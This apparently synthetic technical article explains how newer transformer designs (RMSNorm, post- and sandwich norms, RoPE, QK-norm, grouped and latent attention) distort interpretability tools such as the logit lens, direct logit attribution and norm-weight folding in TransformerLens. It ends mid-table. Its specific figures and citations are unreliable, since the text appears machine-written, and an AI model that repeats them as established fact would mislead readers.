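# How the architecture of modern transformers breaks or distorts interpretability tools

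## What the tools assume and what current models do instead

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its weights, which it learns in training, and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. Most of the work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models. Researchers developed many of their standard tools on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and on small experimental models of similar design. Developers have since replaced most of that design's components. The old tools still run on the new models and return numbers, so a distorted result can look the same as an accurate one.

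Outsiders can check this only on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights and configuration files. Developers of closed frontier models do not publish their architectures, so outsiders do not know how far the same problems arise in those models.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 entries in GPT-2). An embedding matrix, W_E, maps each token to a vector of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. GPT-2 adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position in the text. The sum of these two vectors is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its output to.

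Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. The attention part consists of several heads working side by side. A head multiplies every residual vector x by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, which yield a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights A_ij that sum to one over the positions up to i. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O and adds it to the stream:

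`head output at i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j`

Before each part reads from the stream, GPT-2 applies LayerNorm: it subtracts the vector's mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. A last norm follows the last layer, and then the unembedding W_U turns the vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token:

`logits = W_U · norm(x_final)`

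Another softmax converts the logits to probabilities. GPT-2 ties its embeddings, so the unembedding matrix W_U is the transpose of the embedding matrix W_E.

### Four kinds of tool

The logit lens is the simplest of them. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*. The procedure is to take the residual vector after some middle layer, apply the final norm and the unembedding as though the remaining layers did not exist, and read off the top tokens:

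`lens(l) = W_U · norm(x after layer l)`

On GPT-2, the resulting lists make sense long before the final layer. Early layers give nonsense or words of the right grammatical type. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction is usually near the top, and later layers reorder the candidates. The lists almost never resemble the input token, even though W_U is also the matrix that encoded it.

The mathematics doesn't guarantee such a result. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the vectors arbitrarily at the start of each layer. It would lose no information, but the lens would output gibberish. The lens therefore depends on a shared basis across layers, meaning that a given direction in the stream stands for the same token in the middle of the network as at the end. Two features of training encourage this but don't ensure it. Each layer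 adds a correction to its input, which makes it easy to leave the basis alone, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) favours many small corrections over a few big ones. By 2021 nostalgebraist had tried the lens on other models, up to 2.7 billion parameters, and some of them became far more readable with a modified decoder, so GPT-2 was apparently easier to read with the original lens than those models were.

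Reading attention patterns takes even less work. The researcher runs the model on a text, plots one head's weights A_ij as a grid and looks for structure. For instance, previous-token heads put nearly all their weight on the preceding token. The method treats attention weight as a measure of influence. This can fail even in GPT-2, because position j contributes A_ij multiplied by the vector W_O W_V x_j to the head's output at position i. If that vector is very short, even a weight of 0.9 contributes almost nothing. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note that researchers generally consider raw weights unfaithful as explanations. They describe replacements that use the length of the weighted vector, or its distance from the head's total output.

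Attribution methods ask which components produced a given output. Direct logit attribution exploits the fact that the last residual vector is a sum. Multiplying a sum by W_U gives a sum of products, so the logit of a token t splits into one number per component:

`logit(t) = w_t · embeddings + Σ w_t · (head outputs) + Σ w_t · (MLP outputs)`

Here w_t is the row of W_U for t. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads each, which gives 144 head terms, 12 MLP terms and two embedding terms, not counting biases. The formula leaves out the final norm, as Ferrando and colleagues do in their derivation. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still drop the norms from their equations for the transformer layer, and they note in a footnote that interpretability studies often abstract them away.

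Direct logit attribution covers only what a component writes straight to the output. For effects that pass through later layers, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", save one activation from the first run, insert it at the same place in the second, and record how far the answer moves. Each patch costs a fresh run of the model, and a large model has a great many activations to try. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from a single gradient:

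`estimated effect = (a_saved − a_current) · ∂(score)/∂a`

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each activation in the network, using two forward passes and one backward pass in total. The estimates are linear approximations, so they are inaccurate where the score depends nonlinearly on the activation.

The three methods depend on additivity to different degrees. Direct logit attribution requires the contributions to add up exactly. A single activation patch doesn't require additivity, because it reruns the real model. But researchers usually then rank the components by their separate effects and treat the top ones as the mechanism, which assumes that the effects roughly add.

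Weight-based circuit analysis, finally, can proceed without any input text. Its foundation is the work of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who started from the observation that the heads of a layer act independently and add their results to the stream, so that one can study each head alone. Its four matrices then matter only through two products:

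`W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K`

`W_OV = W_O W_V`

The product W_QK defines the QK (query-key) circuit, which determines where the head attends. Up to a constant factor, the score between positions i and j is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. The product W_OV defines the OV (output-value) circuit, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Queries, keys and values are only intermediate steps in this description. Both products are square matrices as wide as the residual stream, but they have low rank because their rank can't exceed the head's dimension (64 in GPT-2 small).

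Multiplying the embeddings into these products turns them into tables over tokens. W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E scores how strongly each token attends to each other token, and W_U W_OV W_E lists how attending to a token changes the logit of every next token. For a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues could read the behaviour of one-layer attention-only models from these tables. Most heads copied. In one model, judging by the eigenvalues of their OV tables, 10 of 12 heads tended to raise the probability of the tokens they attended to. The tables also revealed errors that the design forces on the model. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay", because one matrix determines which token the head attends to and a separate one determines how that token affects the output. In two-layer models, multiplying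 one head's output weights into the next head's QK circuit exposed induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it.

All this treats the head as a unit with its own fixed matrices. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged their simplifications. They left MLPs out of most of the analysis, ignored biases and layer normalization in the main equations, and suggested training future models with batch normalization, which folds completely into the weights. They also chose a position scheme that keeps positions out of the residual stream and, unlike the rotary embeddings that are now the usual choice, doesn't distort the QK matrix.

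### What developers changed, and why

The table compares GPT-2 with seven later open-weight models. A pre-norm model normalizes each layer's input, a post-norm model normalizes each layer's output, and a sandwich-norm model normalizes both. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square and applies a gain, without subtracting the mean. RoPE (rotary position embedding) rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. QK-norm applies an RMSNorm to the queries and keys before their dot product. Local layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, while global layers attend to the whole text.

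*transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*, the adapter code in the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, documents the norms and position schemes of several of these families. The table takes OLMo 2's norm placement from *The novelty exposed* (2026), a comparison of 40 technical reports, and its last row from the technical report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). DeepSeek-V3's head count and latent size match those on *DeepSeek V4*, an unsigned web page that compares DeepSeek's configuration files. For the other models, the public configuration specifies the head count, and every model's configuration specifies whether its embeddings are tied.

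| Model | Norm | Positions | Query / key-value heads | Embeddings | Special attention features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | LayerNorm, pre-norm | learned vectors added to the input | 12 / 12 | tied | biases on all projections |
| Llama 3 8B | RMSNorm, pre-norm | RoPE | 32 / 8 | untied | shared key-value heads only |
| Qwen3 8B | RMSNorm, pre-norm | RoPE | 32 / 8 | untied | QK-norm |
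| Gemma 3 27B | RMSNorm, sandwich | RoPE, set separately for local and global layers | 32 / 16 | tied | QK-norm; five local layers to one global |
| OLMo 2 7B | RMSNorm, post-norm | RoPE | 32 / 32 | untied | QK-norm |
| DeepSeek-V3 | RMSNorm, pre-norm | RoPE on part of each head | 128 / one latent of 512 numbers | untied | latent attention |
| gpt-oss-120b | RMSNorm, pre-norm | RoPE | 64 / 8 | untied | local and global layers alternate; learned sink score per head |
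| Muse Glimmer 30B | – | RoPE in local layers only | 32 / 2 | untied | gated attention; three local layers to one global |

Model designers changed the attention heads to save memory. While generating text, a model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the key-value cache, which grows with every token. Grouped-query attention (GQA) shrinks the cache by letting several query heads share one key head and one value head. This makes the cache in Llama 3 8B a quarter of the size it would be with separate heads, and the cache in Muse Glimmer a sixteenth. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), DeepSeek's alternative, rebuilds the keys and values of all heads from one compressed vector per token. Local layers also save memory because they can discard the keys and values of tokens that have left the window.

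The Qwen3 developers added QK-norm "to ensure stable training", as quoted in *The novelty exposed*. In the standard model library, Qwen3's code differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, apart from an optional window that is off by default. The change is small, but it matters for analysis because it puts a token-dependent division between W_Q and W_K. OLMo 2 combines QK-norm with norms on the outputs for a similar reason. According to *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a study of how such choices affect long-context training, models with output norms are more sensitive to large attention scores, and their training can diverge without QK-norm.

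Models use RMSNorm mainly for speed, since it skips the mean. The position schemes are meant to handle long texts. Muse Glimmer's developers apply RoPE only in the local layers so that the context can be extended later, and the global layers rely on the position signal accumulated in the residual stream. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) describes how Gemma 4 rotates only part of each head, with a quarter of the usual frequencies.

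The case for separate input and output embedding matrices depends on how many parameters the second one adds. In GPT-2 small, the single shared matrix already holds almost a third of all parameters, so a second would have made the model much larger. Muse Glimmer has two matrices, each with about 1.34 billion parameters, or under 5% of the language model. At that size, a second matrix adds relatively little, and the output embeddings no longer have to match the input embeddings, though Gemma 3 still uses one matrix for both.

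Some of the newest models change more than the head. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, classified 58 model releases from 2022 to September 2026 by attention type. Hybrids, which mix different mechanisms, accounted for none of the 6 releases from 2022–2023, 9 of 25 from 2024–2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026. The sample is hand-picked, and models that only alternate local and global attention count as hybrids. The category also includes Qwen3.8-27B, in which three of every four layers keep a fixed-size recurrent state instead of a list of past tokens, so those layers have no conventional attention pattern to draw. But all eleven leading open-weight models in the survey keep some layers that look up stored tokens or compressed groups of them, and K2-Horizon, released in September 2026, still uses ordinary GQA in every layer.

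DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, alters both the attention and the stream. Some of its layers pool the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explains, at a ratio of four to one, so an attention weight on a pooled entry no longer points at a single token. The saving is large: at a context of one million tokens, the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts the Pro model's cache at 10% of its predecessor's. The residual stream, meanwhile, becomes several parallel streams, and a layer F no longer simply adds its output to them:

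`X_(l+1) = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)`

The model computes the mixing matrices A, B and C partly from the current token's state. For stability, the developers constrain B so that it cannot amplify the signal. If one freezes the matrices for a given prompt, the final state is still a sum of layer outputs, but each term is multiplied by the product of all later B matrices, which changes from token to token. Standard direct logit attribution does not account for these products.

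### Which feature disturbs which tool

Two features in the grid, massive activations and attention sinks, are by-products of training found in both GPT-2 and its successors. Massive activations are extreme values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens. Attention sinks are tokens, usually the first in the text, that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. In the grid, "strong" means a feature can invalidate the standard reading, "partial" means it affects some uses or requires extra care, and a dash means it has little or no direct effect.

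| Feature | Logit lens | Attention patterns | Attribution | Weight-based circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms on layer inputs and before the unembedding | partial | – | strong | partial |
| Norms on layer outputs | – | – | strong | strong |
| Untied embeddings | strong | – | partial | partial |
| Massive activations | strong | partial | strong | – |
| Attention sinks | – | strong | partial | – |
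| RoPE | – | – | – | strong (QK) |
| QK-norm | – | – | – | strong (QK) |
| Grouped-query attention | – | – | partial | partial |
| Latent attention | – | – | partial | strong |

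## Folding normalization weights into the matrices that follow

In a pre-norm transformer, a matrix such as W_Q multiplies norm(x), not the residual vector x. The norm has learned weights, which an analysis of W_Q alone leaves out. Folding multiplies these weights into the next matrix so that an analysis of the product includes them.

### The two norms step by step

For a residual vector x with d coordinates, the two norms perform these steps:

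| Step | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center | c = x − mean(x) · **1** | none, so c = x | yes |
| Divide by size | u = c / s, with s = √(mean(c²) + ε) | the same | no |
| Apply the gain | v = g ⊙ u | the same | yes |
| Add the bias | y = v + b | none | yes, apart from the constant |

Here **1** is the vector (1, 1, …, 1), ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

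Centering is linear because the mean is a fixed weighted sum of the coordinates. In matrix form, c = Px with P = I − **1****1**ᵀ/d. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir et al., 2026) describes the effect geometrically: P removes the part of x along the uniform vector, and the division then scales the remainder to length √d.

No fixed matrix can reproduce the division. Doubling x also doubles s, so u stays the same (ignoring ε), whereas a matrix would double its output.

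### Moving the gain into the next matrix

Let W be any matrix that reads the norm's output, with a bias a, and let D_g be the diagonal matrix with the gains on its diagonal. Then:

`W (g ⊙ u + b) + a = (W D_g) u + (W b + a)`

The effective matrix W D_g is W with each column multiplied by the gain of the corresponding input coordinate. The norm's bias becomes part of the next layer's bias. The equation holds for every u, so folding is exact except for rounding. If the next layer has no bias, folding must add one, as TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* does for the queries, keys and values of GPT-Neo. RMSNorm has no bias, so folding moves only its gain.

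Folding leaves the scale factor, 1/s, outside the matrix. Each norm has one scale factor per token, which multiplies all coordinates equally, so the folded matrix gives the correct relative importance of the coordinates at any one token. Comparing strengths between tokens or splitting a logit into contributions also requires the scale factors.

If a neuron with weights (1, 1) reads a two-coordinate stream through an RMSNorm with gain (2, 0.5), its effective weights are (2, 0.5). It is therefore four times as sensitive to the first coordinate as to the second, although its raw weights are equal. For the stream vector x = (1, 3), the second coordinate appears to contribute three quarters of the neuron's input when calculated with the raw weights. With the effective weights, the contributions are 2/√5 and 1.5/√5, so the first coordinate contributes more.

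Raw weights are misleading mainly when the gains are unequal, since folding in equal gains would only rescale the matrix. Trained gains can become very large. On Ceramic AI's company blog, Liu, Costello and Costello report norm weights of around 300 in the later layers of Gemma. A maximum doesn't show how uneven the gains are, but a few values that large among ordinary ones would distort a raw reading far more than the factor of four in the example.

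Raw weights mislead more in the QK circuit than in the OV circuit. Queries and keys both read from the norm, so the gain enters twice:

`W_QK becomes D_g W_QK D_g`

`W_OV becomes W_OV D_g`

Suppose a head's raw QK matrix is the identity, so that it matches each coordinate with itself at equal strength. Folding in the same gain of (2, 0.5) changes these strengths to 4 and 0.25, a ratio of 16.

LayerNorm's bias also matters here because it adds a constant part to every query and every key. The softmax cancels any term that is the same for all keys, but it does not cancel the product of the query's constant part with the key. That term raises or lowers a key token's score regardless of the query token.

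Folding also unties GPT-2's embedding and unembedding matrices. It moves the final norm's gain into the unembedding, which becomes W_U D_g, but leaves W_E unchanged, so the effective unembedding is no longer the transpose of W_E.

### Centering the weights that write to the stream

A pre-norm model with LayerNorm can be simplified further. LayerNorm subtracts the mean before each component reads the stream, so the part of the stream along the uniform vector has no effect. One can remove that part by applying P, the projection that subtracts the mean, to everything that writes to the stream: the embeddings, the attention and MLP output matrices, and their biases. The stream then holds Px instead of x. Since P(Px) = Px, every LayerNorm returns exactly what it returned before. The vectors in the stream now have mean zero, so their standard deviation equals their root mean square. Without their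 learned parameters, LayerNorm and RMSNorm therefore perform the same operation on this stream.

In a model trained with RMSNorm, centering changes the computation. Take x = (3, 1). Its root mean square is √5, so RMSNorm without a gain returns about (1.34, 0.45). Subtracting the mean first gives (1, −1), whose root mean square is 1, so RMSNorm returns it unchanged. The second coordinate has changed sign. LayerNorm returns (1, −1) whether or not x is centered first.

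Centering would change a real RMSNorm model more if more of the stream lay along the uniform vector. Gupta and colleagues measured this by passing one million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models of up to 8 billion parameters, five with LayerNorm and two (Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B) with RMSNorm. In every model except GPT-2 XL, the hidden vectors formed an angle of 90 degrees with the uniform vector on average, with little spread, even before normalization. The researchers also trained pairs of GPT-2-style models, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, that differed only in the type of norm. The average was again 90 degrees, throughout training and for both norms. They conclude that LayerNorm's mean subtraction is redundant and recommend RMSNorm, which takes less computation.

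Centering is therefore a good approximation for interpreting the two Llama models, but it is not exact. If x forms an angle θ with the uniform vector, centering removes a fraction cos²θ of its squared length and rotates it by |90° − θ|. At 89 degrees, centering removes 0.03% of the squared length and rotates x by one degree.

The model may still use the direction of the uniform vector, even though it carries only a small share of the length. Gupta and colleagues found that the angles to randomly chosen vectors also averaged 90 degrees, so the uniform vector behaves like any other direction. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, an average direction carries only 1/4096 of the squared length, but a layer can still read information from it. Centering a Llama model therefore deletes a more or less arbitrary direction without any benefit, since RMSNorm has no mean subtraction to simplify.

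In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, centering is exact because the model uses LayerNorm, and it removes a component of the raw stream vectors that no layer can use. If left in, that component affects any measurement of the vectors' lengths or the angles between them.

### What TransformerLens does to the weights

TransformerLens offers these transformations as options. Its original loader applies the three below by default, and also moves value biases into the output bias (source code in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*).

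| Option | What it does | Where it is exact | What changes for the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | multiplies each norm's gain, and LayerNorm's bias, into the matrices that read from it | norms on layer inputs, of either type | every reading matrix |
| `center_writing_weights` | removes the uniform component from everything written to the stream | LayerNorm only | the stream vectors |
| `center_unembed` | subtracts the average row of W_U from every row | any model that feeds its logits straight into a softmax | the logits, but not the probabilities |

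The third option works because adding a constant to all of the softmax's inputs doesn't change its output. For example, logits of (5, 3, 1) and (2, 0, −2) give the same probabilities. Without this centering, a head that raises every logit by 3 appears to strongly support the correct answer, although it has no effect on the prediction. Gemma 2 is an exception because it applies a bounded function to its logits before the softmax, so adding a constant to those logits does change the probabilities.

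After folding, the loader replaces each norm with a version that has no learned weights and only centers and rescales its input (for LayerNorm) or only rescales it (for RMSNorm). The folding function can also center the matrices that read each norm's output. This is harmless after LayerNorm, whose output has mean zero before the gain is applied, but the developers say to disable it for RMSNorm.

The loader doesn't fold the norm weights of mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. It prints a warning that these weights can't be folded and leaves them all unchanged, including those before attention. Folding is mathematically possible, since one could multiply the gain into the router and every expert. The same call returns folded weights for Llama 3 and raw ones for Mixtral, so a user who overlooks the warning may compare the two as if both had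 been processed the same way.

Folding also rounds the weights again, which is risky in mixture-of-experts models because a tiny difference can make the router choose a different expert, and the outputs then diverge much further. In a half-precision test on Mixtral reported in TransformerLens' *Special Cases*, the logits differed from those of the original implementation, and the absolute error had a standard deviation of about 0.002. The developers suggest skipping weight processing for these models or using higher precision.

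Version 3.0 turned off weight processing by default for all models. The old loader rebuilt each model inside TransformerLens. The new one, TransformerBridge, wraps the original Hugging Face implementation and keeps its raw weights. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), which announced the release on 17 April, described weight processing as "now opt-in", so users who want the old behaviour have to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading.

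The model's predictions are the same either way, which makes the difference easy to miss. The TransformerLens migration guide lists the attention weight attributes, such as `W_Q` and `W_K`, among the parts of the interface that need no migration. A script that multiplies them into a QK matrix will run under both loaders, but for GPT-2 it gets folded weights from the old loader and raw weights from the new one. The two QK matrices differ by the factors of D_g on either side, so someone who reruns a published weight analysis with the new loader can get different numbers even if the original work has no errors.

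TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends turning on the mode for the logit lens and direct logit attribution, because raw weights give "different (wrong) attributions". The error occurs when raw weights are used with older code that assumes the gain is already in W_U and so never applies it. Raw weights work well in a calculation that applies the gain separately.

### Norms on layer outputs

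Folding runs into trouble with post-norm models such as OLMo 2. YunchaoYang (2025), who proposed adding the model to the library fairseq2, gives the order as layer, norm, residual addition:

`x_new = x + g ⊙ z / rms(z), where z = F(x)`

The original 2017 transformer also normalized after each layer, but it normalized the sum x + F(x), which OLMo 2 leaves unnormalized.

The stream thus enters W_Q, W_K and W_V without a norm in between, and those matrices have no input gain to absorb. The gain sits behind the layer's last matrix, W_O in the case of attention. An obvious idea is to move it upstream, replacing W_O with D_g W_O. This changes z to D_g z, but the norm then also computes its root mean square from the changed vector:

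`original: D_g z / rms(z)`

`after the move: D_g z / rms(D_g z)`

The original and altered outputs agree for every z only if every gain is 1 or −1. With the gain (2, 0.5) and z = (1, 1), the original output is (2, 0.5), and the altered model returns about (1.37, 0.34). This vector has the right direction but is too short by a factor of 1.46. For z = (3, 1), the factor is 1.90. Because the factor varies from token to token, no constant can correct the error. If the gain were 2 in every coordinate, the division would cancel it.

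One can still include the gain when analyzing a later matrix W. W acts on this layer's contribution through the product W D_g W_O, divided by rms(z), so the OV circuit of an OLMo 2 head is D_g W_O W_V, up to a scale factor that all heads in the layer share. But one cannot fold the gain into W itself, because W multiplies the sum of many layers' outputs, each with its own gain.

In TransformerLens, the name `ln1` normally refers to the norm before attention, but for OLMo 2 it refers to the norm after attention. Standard folding code, which assumes the usual order, would multiply that norm's gain into W_Q, W_K and W_V, which never receive the norm's output. The adapter for OLMo 2 therefore turns standard folding off. In *Add Olmo2 architecture adapter tests*, RecreationalMath proposed a test to keep it off, arguing that folding such a norm "would corrupt the weights".

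Recorded activations depend on the same naming. TransformerLens normally reads the residual stream between attention and the MLP from the input of `ln2`. In OLMo 2, `ln2` receives the MLP's output, so the adapter records the MLP's input instead.

The first OLMo normalizes its layer inputs, but its LayerNorm has a gain fixed at one and a bias fixed at zero, as documented in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo module*, so there is nothing to fold. OLMo 3 keeps the output norms of OLMo 2, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/pretrained/weight_conversions/olmo3.py* (2026). The final norm of OLMo 2 comes directly before the unembedding, so one can still fold its gain into W_U as usual.

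Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use sandwich norm, with a gain on each side of the layer:

`x_new = x + g_out ⊙ z / rms(z), where z = F(g_in ⊙ x / rms(x))`

In Gemma, the input gain g_in folds into the reading matrices exactly as in Llama. The output gain g_out cannot fold into W_O, for the same reason as in OLMo 2. Folding therefore corrects W_V, but the product W_O W_V still gives the wrong relative sizes for the coordinates the head writes to. In terms of the original weights, the full OV circuit is D_out W_O W_V D_in, again up to scale factors, where D_in and D_out are the diagonal matrices of the two gains.

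### Fused matrices and gains stored as offsets

The remaining difficulties come from how developers store the weights. Many models stack W_Q, W_K and W_V in one fused matrix. The math of folding stays the same, since each column is still multiplied by its gain, but the software has to find which rows belong to which matrix. For InternLM2, a family of Chinese open-weight models, the standard folding routine would find no separate query, key and value matrices and skip attention without warning, leaving the attention weights unfolded while the MLP weights are folded. The TransformerLens adapter code avoids this by splitting and folding the fused matrix itself. Guessing how to split the matrix can also go wrong. CodeGen, a model for writing code, divides its fused matrix into four blocks and stores the rows in each block in the order query, value, key, so cutting the matrix into equal thirds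 would mix all three.

In Cohere's models, attention and the MLP run in parallel and read the same normalized vector, so the same gain has to go into both sets of matrices. Although the design is recent, it still uses LayerNorm. This version subtracts the mean but has no bias, so centering the weights that write to the residual stream remains exact. The model also multiplies its logits by a constant, 1/16 by default, which the adapter folds into the unembedding. Because the embeddings are tied, the code first copies the matrix so that the input embeddings keep their original scale.

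Gemma stores its gains in an unusual form. In the first three generations, the number in the weight file is the gain's difference from one:

`y = (1 + w) ⊙ x / rms(x)`

Code changes in separate projects confirm the convention. A fix for Gemma checkpoints from PyTorch adds the missing 1 to the norm weights. According to a TransformerLens adapter for Gemma 4, that model has no offset, unlike Gemma 1 to 3. Software that adds 1 to the norm weights of every Gemma model will therefore get Gemma 4's weights wrong.

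Forgetting to add 1 to Gemma's stored norm weights before folding them can change signs as well as scale. A true gain of (2, 0.5) is stored as (1, −0.5). Folding the stored numbers into reading weights of (1, 1) gives (1, −0.5) instead of (2, 0.5), so the second coordinate appears to push the neuron down when it pushes it up. Liu and colleagues noticed negative norm weights in Gemma and took them as a sign that something had gone wrong in training. If those are the stored values, only the ones below −1 are negative gains.

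Errors of this kind show up at once when the model generates text. llama.cpp, a program for running models, adds the 1 to Gemma 2's normalization weights when it converts the model to its own file format. vLLM, another such program, is written for the original weights and adds 1 again, which would turn the gain (2, 0.5) into (3, 1.5). kitaekatt, in *[Bugfix] Apply RMSNorm weight correction for Gemma2 GGUF models*, traced the resulting gibberish to this double addition. A researcher who only multiplies matrices, without generating text, would get no such warning.

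## Attributing an output through a norm that cannot be folded away

Folding moves the final norm's gain into the unembedding but leaves the division by the scale factor, s. Direct logit attribution must account for this division, but s depends on all the components whose contributions the method is meant to separate.

### Freezing the scale factor

Let c_1, c_2 and so on be the component outputs that add up to the last residual vector x, and let w_t be the row for token t in the folded unembedding. Leaving aside the constant from LayerNorm's bias, the logit is:

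`logit(t) = w_t · x / s = Σ_i (w_t · c_i) / s`

The standard method is to run the model once, record s and treat it as a constant. Each component then receives the share (w_t · c_i) / s, and the shares add up exactly to the observed logit.

Removing a component also changes s, so the logit would not fall by exactly that component's share. Suppose x = (3, 4) is the sum of the components (3, 0) and (0, 4). Its root mean square is 3.54, so RMSNorm without a gain returns (0.85, 1.13). Removing the first component lowers the root mean square to 2.83, which raises the second component's normalized value from 1.13 to 1.41 even though the component itself is unchanged.

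For a token with w_t = (1, 1), the logit is 1.98. The first component's share is 0.85, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.57. This drop is the component's direct effect:

`direct effect of c = w_t · x / s(x) − w_t · (x − c) / s(x − c)`

The direct effect covers only the change at the final norm and the unembedding. A full ablation deletes the component's output where the component writes it, so the outputs of later layers also change.

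Differentiating through the norm gives a third set of numbers. Here each estimate is the component multiplied by the gradient of the logit:

| Component | Share with s frozen | Gradient estimate | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| (0, 4) | 1.13 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| Sum | 1.98 | 0 | 1.13 |

Only the shares add up to the logit. The gradient estimates sum to zero, as they always do at a norm, because scaling the whole vector x leaves the normalized vector unchanged, so the gradient along x is zero. In the example, the gradient also gives the second component the wrong sign. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes the same problem in real models, where gradients include the norm's compensation and therefore underestimate components' contributions. It proposes holding the scale factor constant during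 the backward pass. In the example, this returns the frozen shares, which have the right signs but are too large.

### Why small changes in scale matter

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived an exact formula for how a logit changes when an ablation shifts the scale factor from s to s′. For the complete removal of one component, it can be rearranged to give the error of the frozen share:

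`share − direct effect = (s/s′ − 1) · (logit − share)`

The error depends on the rest of the logit, which may be far larger than the component's share. Suppose a head contributes 0.3 to a logit of 15, and s/s′ is 1.02. The error is then 0.02 × 14.7, or about 0.29. The direct effect is only about 0.01, so removing the head would barely change the logit.

Comparing two tokens reduces the problem, because the formula also holds for the difference between two logits, which is usually much smaller than either logit. If the same head contributes 0.3 to a difference of 3, the error is 0.05. Attributions of logit differences are therefore more reliable than attributions of single logits, unless the difference is very large.

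Rushing and Nanda measured s/s′ for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where the head most strongly supported the correct answer. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, 99% when they used its average output, and 100% when they used zeros. They tentatively suggest that components supporting the same answer tend to point in similar directions, so removing one shortens the stream. For another last-layer head, replacing its output with zeros sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been supporting it. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in this model, so only the final norm could have responded to the change.

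Rushing and Nanda studied these effects as part of self-repair, a model's tendency to compensate for an ablated component. They estimate that the norm's scale factor accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair of direct effects, and note that the mechanism works the same way in RMSNorm.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) separates the norm's effect from the response of other heads. It recorded the denominators of every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small, then repeated the ablations with those denominators fixed. Heads already documented as backups kept 81% of their growth, so most of the compensation in this circuit comes from something other than rescaling. Freezing the norms also made backup heads easier to distinguish from the rest, raising the area under the curve (where 1 means perfect separation) from 0.941 to 0.983.

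The error doesn't always change the conclusion. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) first multiplied the outputs of individual neurons by the unembedding, then measured their direct effects by patching. For the three most important neurons in one MLP, the results of the two methods differed only in magnitude. That is reassuring if the goal is to find which tokens a neuron promotes, but less so if it is to measure how much of the answer the neuron explains.

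Models with norms on layer outputs have a second scale factor in the way. In OLMo 2, where the norm acts on the sum of the head outputs o_h, the share of one head is:

`share of head h = w_t · (g ⊙ o_h) / (s_layer · s_final)`

Removing the head changes both divisors. The layer's divisor can change much more, because it depends only on the heads in that layer, not on the whole stream. In the extreme case where only one head in the layer is active, halving its output has no effect, because the norm restores the original size. Freezing both divisors still gives shares that add up exactly, but the gap between shares and direct effects can be wider than in Llama.

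### Removing the norms by fine-tuning

Since the division causes the error, one remedy is to train the model to work without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues did this for all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), extending a 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over the tokens in a batch. The resulting operation is linear apart from an added constant, so it can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

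Replacing every norm at once damaged the model beyond repair, so the researchers removed one norm at a time and fine-tuned the model for a few steps after each removal. They removed the norms before the MLPs first, then those on the query-key path, then those on the value path, and the final norm last. In GPT-2 small, the removals lasted from step 20 to step 104 of a 300-step run, with about half a million tokens per step.

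An early version of this procedure worked on GPT-2 small but not on the larger models. For those, the researchers added a penalty that pushes the residual vectors at different positions towards the same standard deviation, since a fixed divisor works only if the true divisor varies little. They excluded the first token and end-of-text tokens when calculating the target standard deviation, because these tokens have unusually large residual vectors.

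The table gives the cross-entropy loss on OpenWebText, the fine-tuning dataset. The control models received the same amount of fine-tuning but kept their norms. The last column compares the norm-free model with the original GPT-2 on a filtered version of the Pile, a broader text collection.

| Model | Steps | Control | Without norms | Increase over control | Increase over original on filtered Pile |
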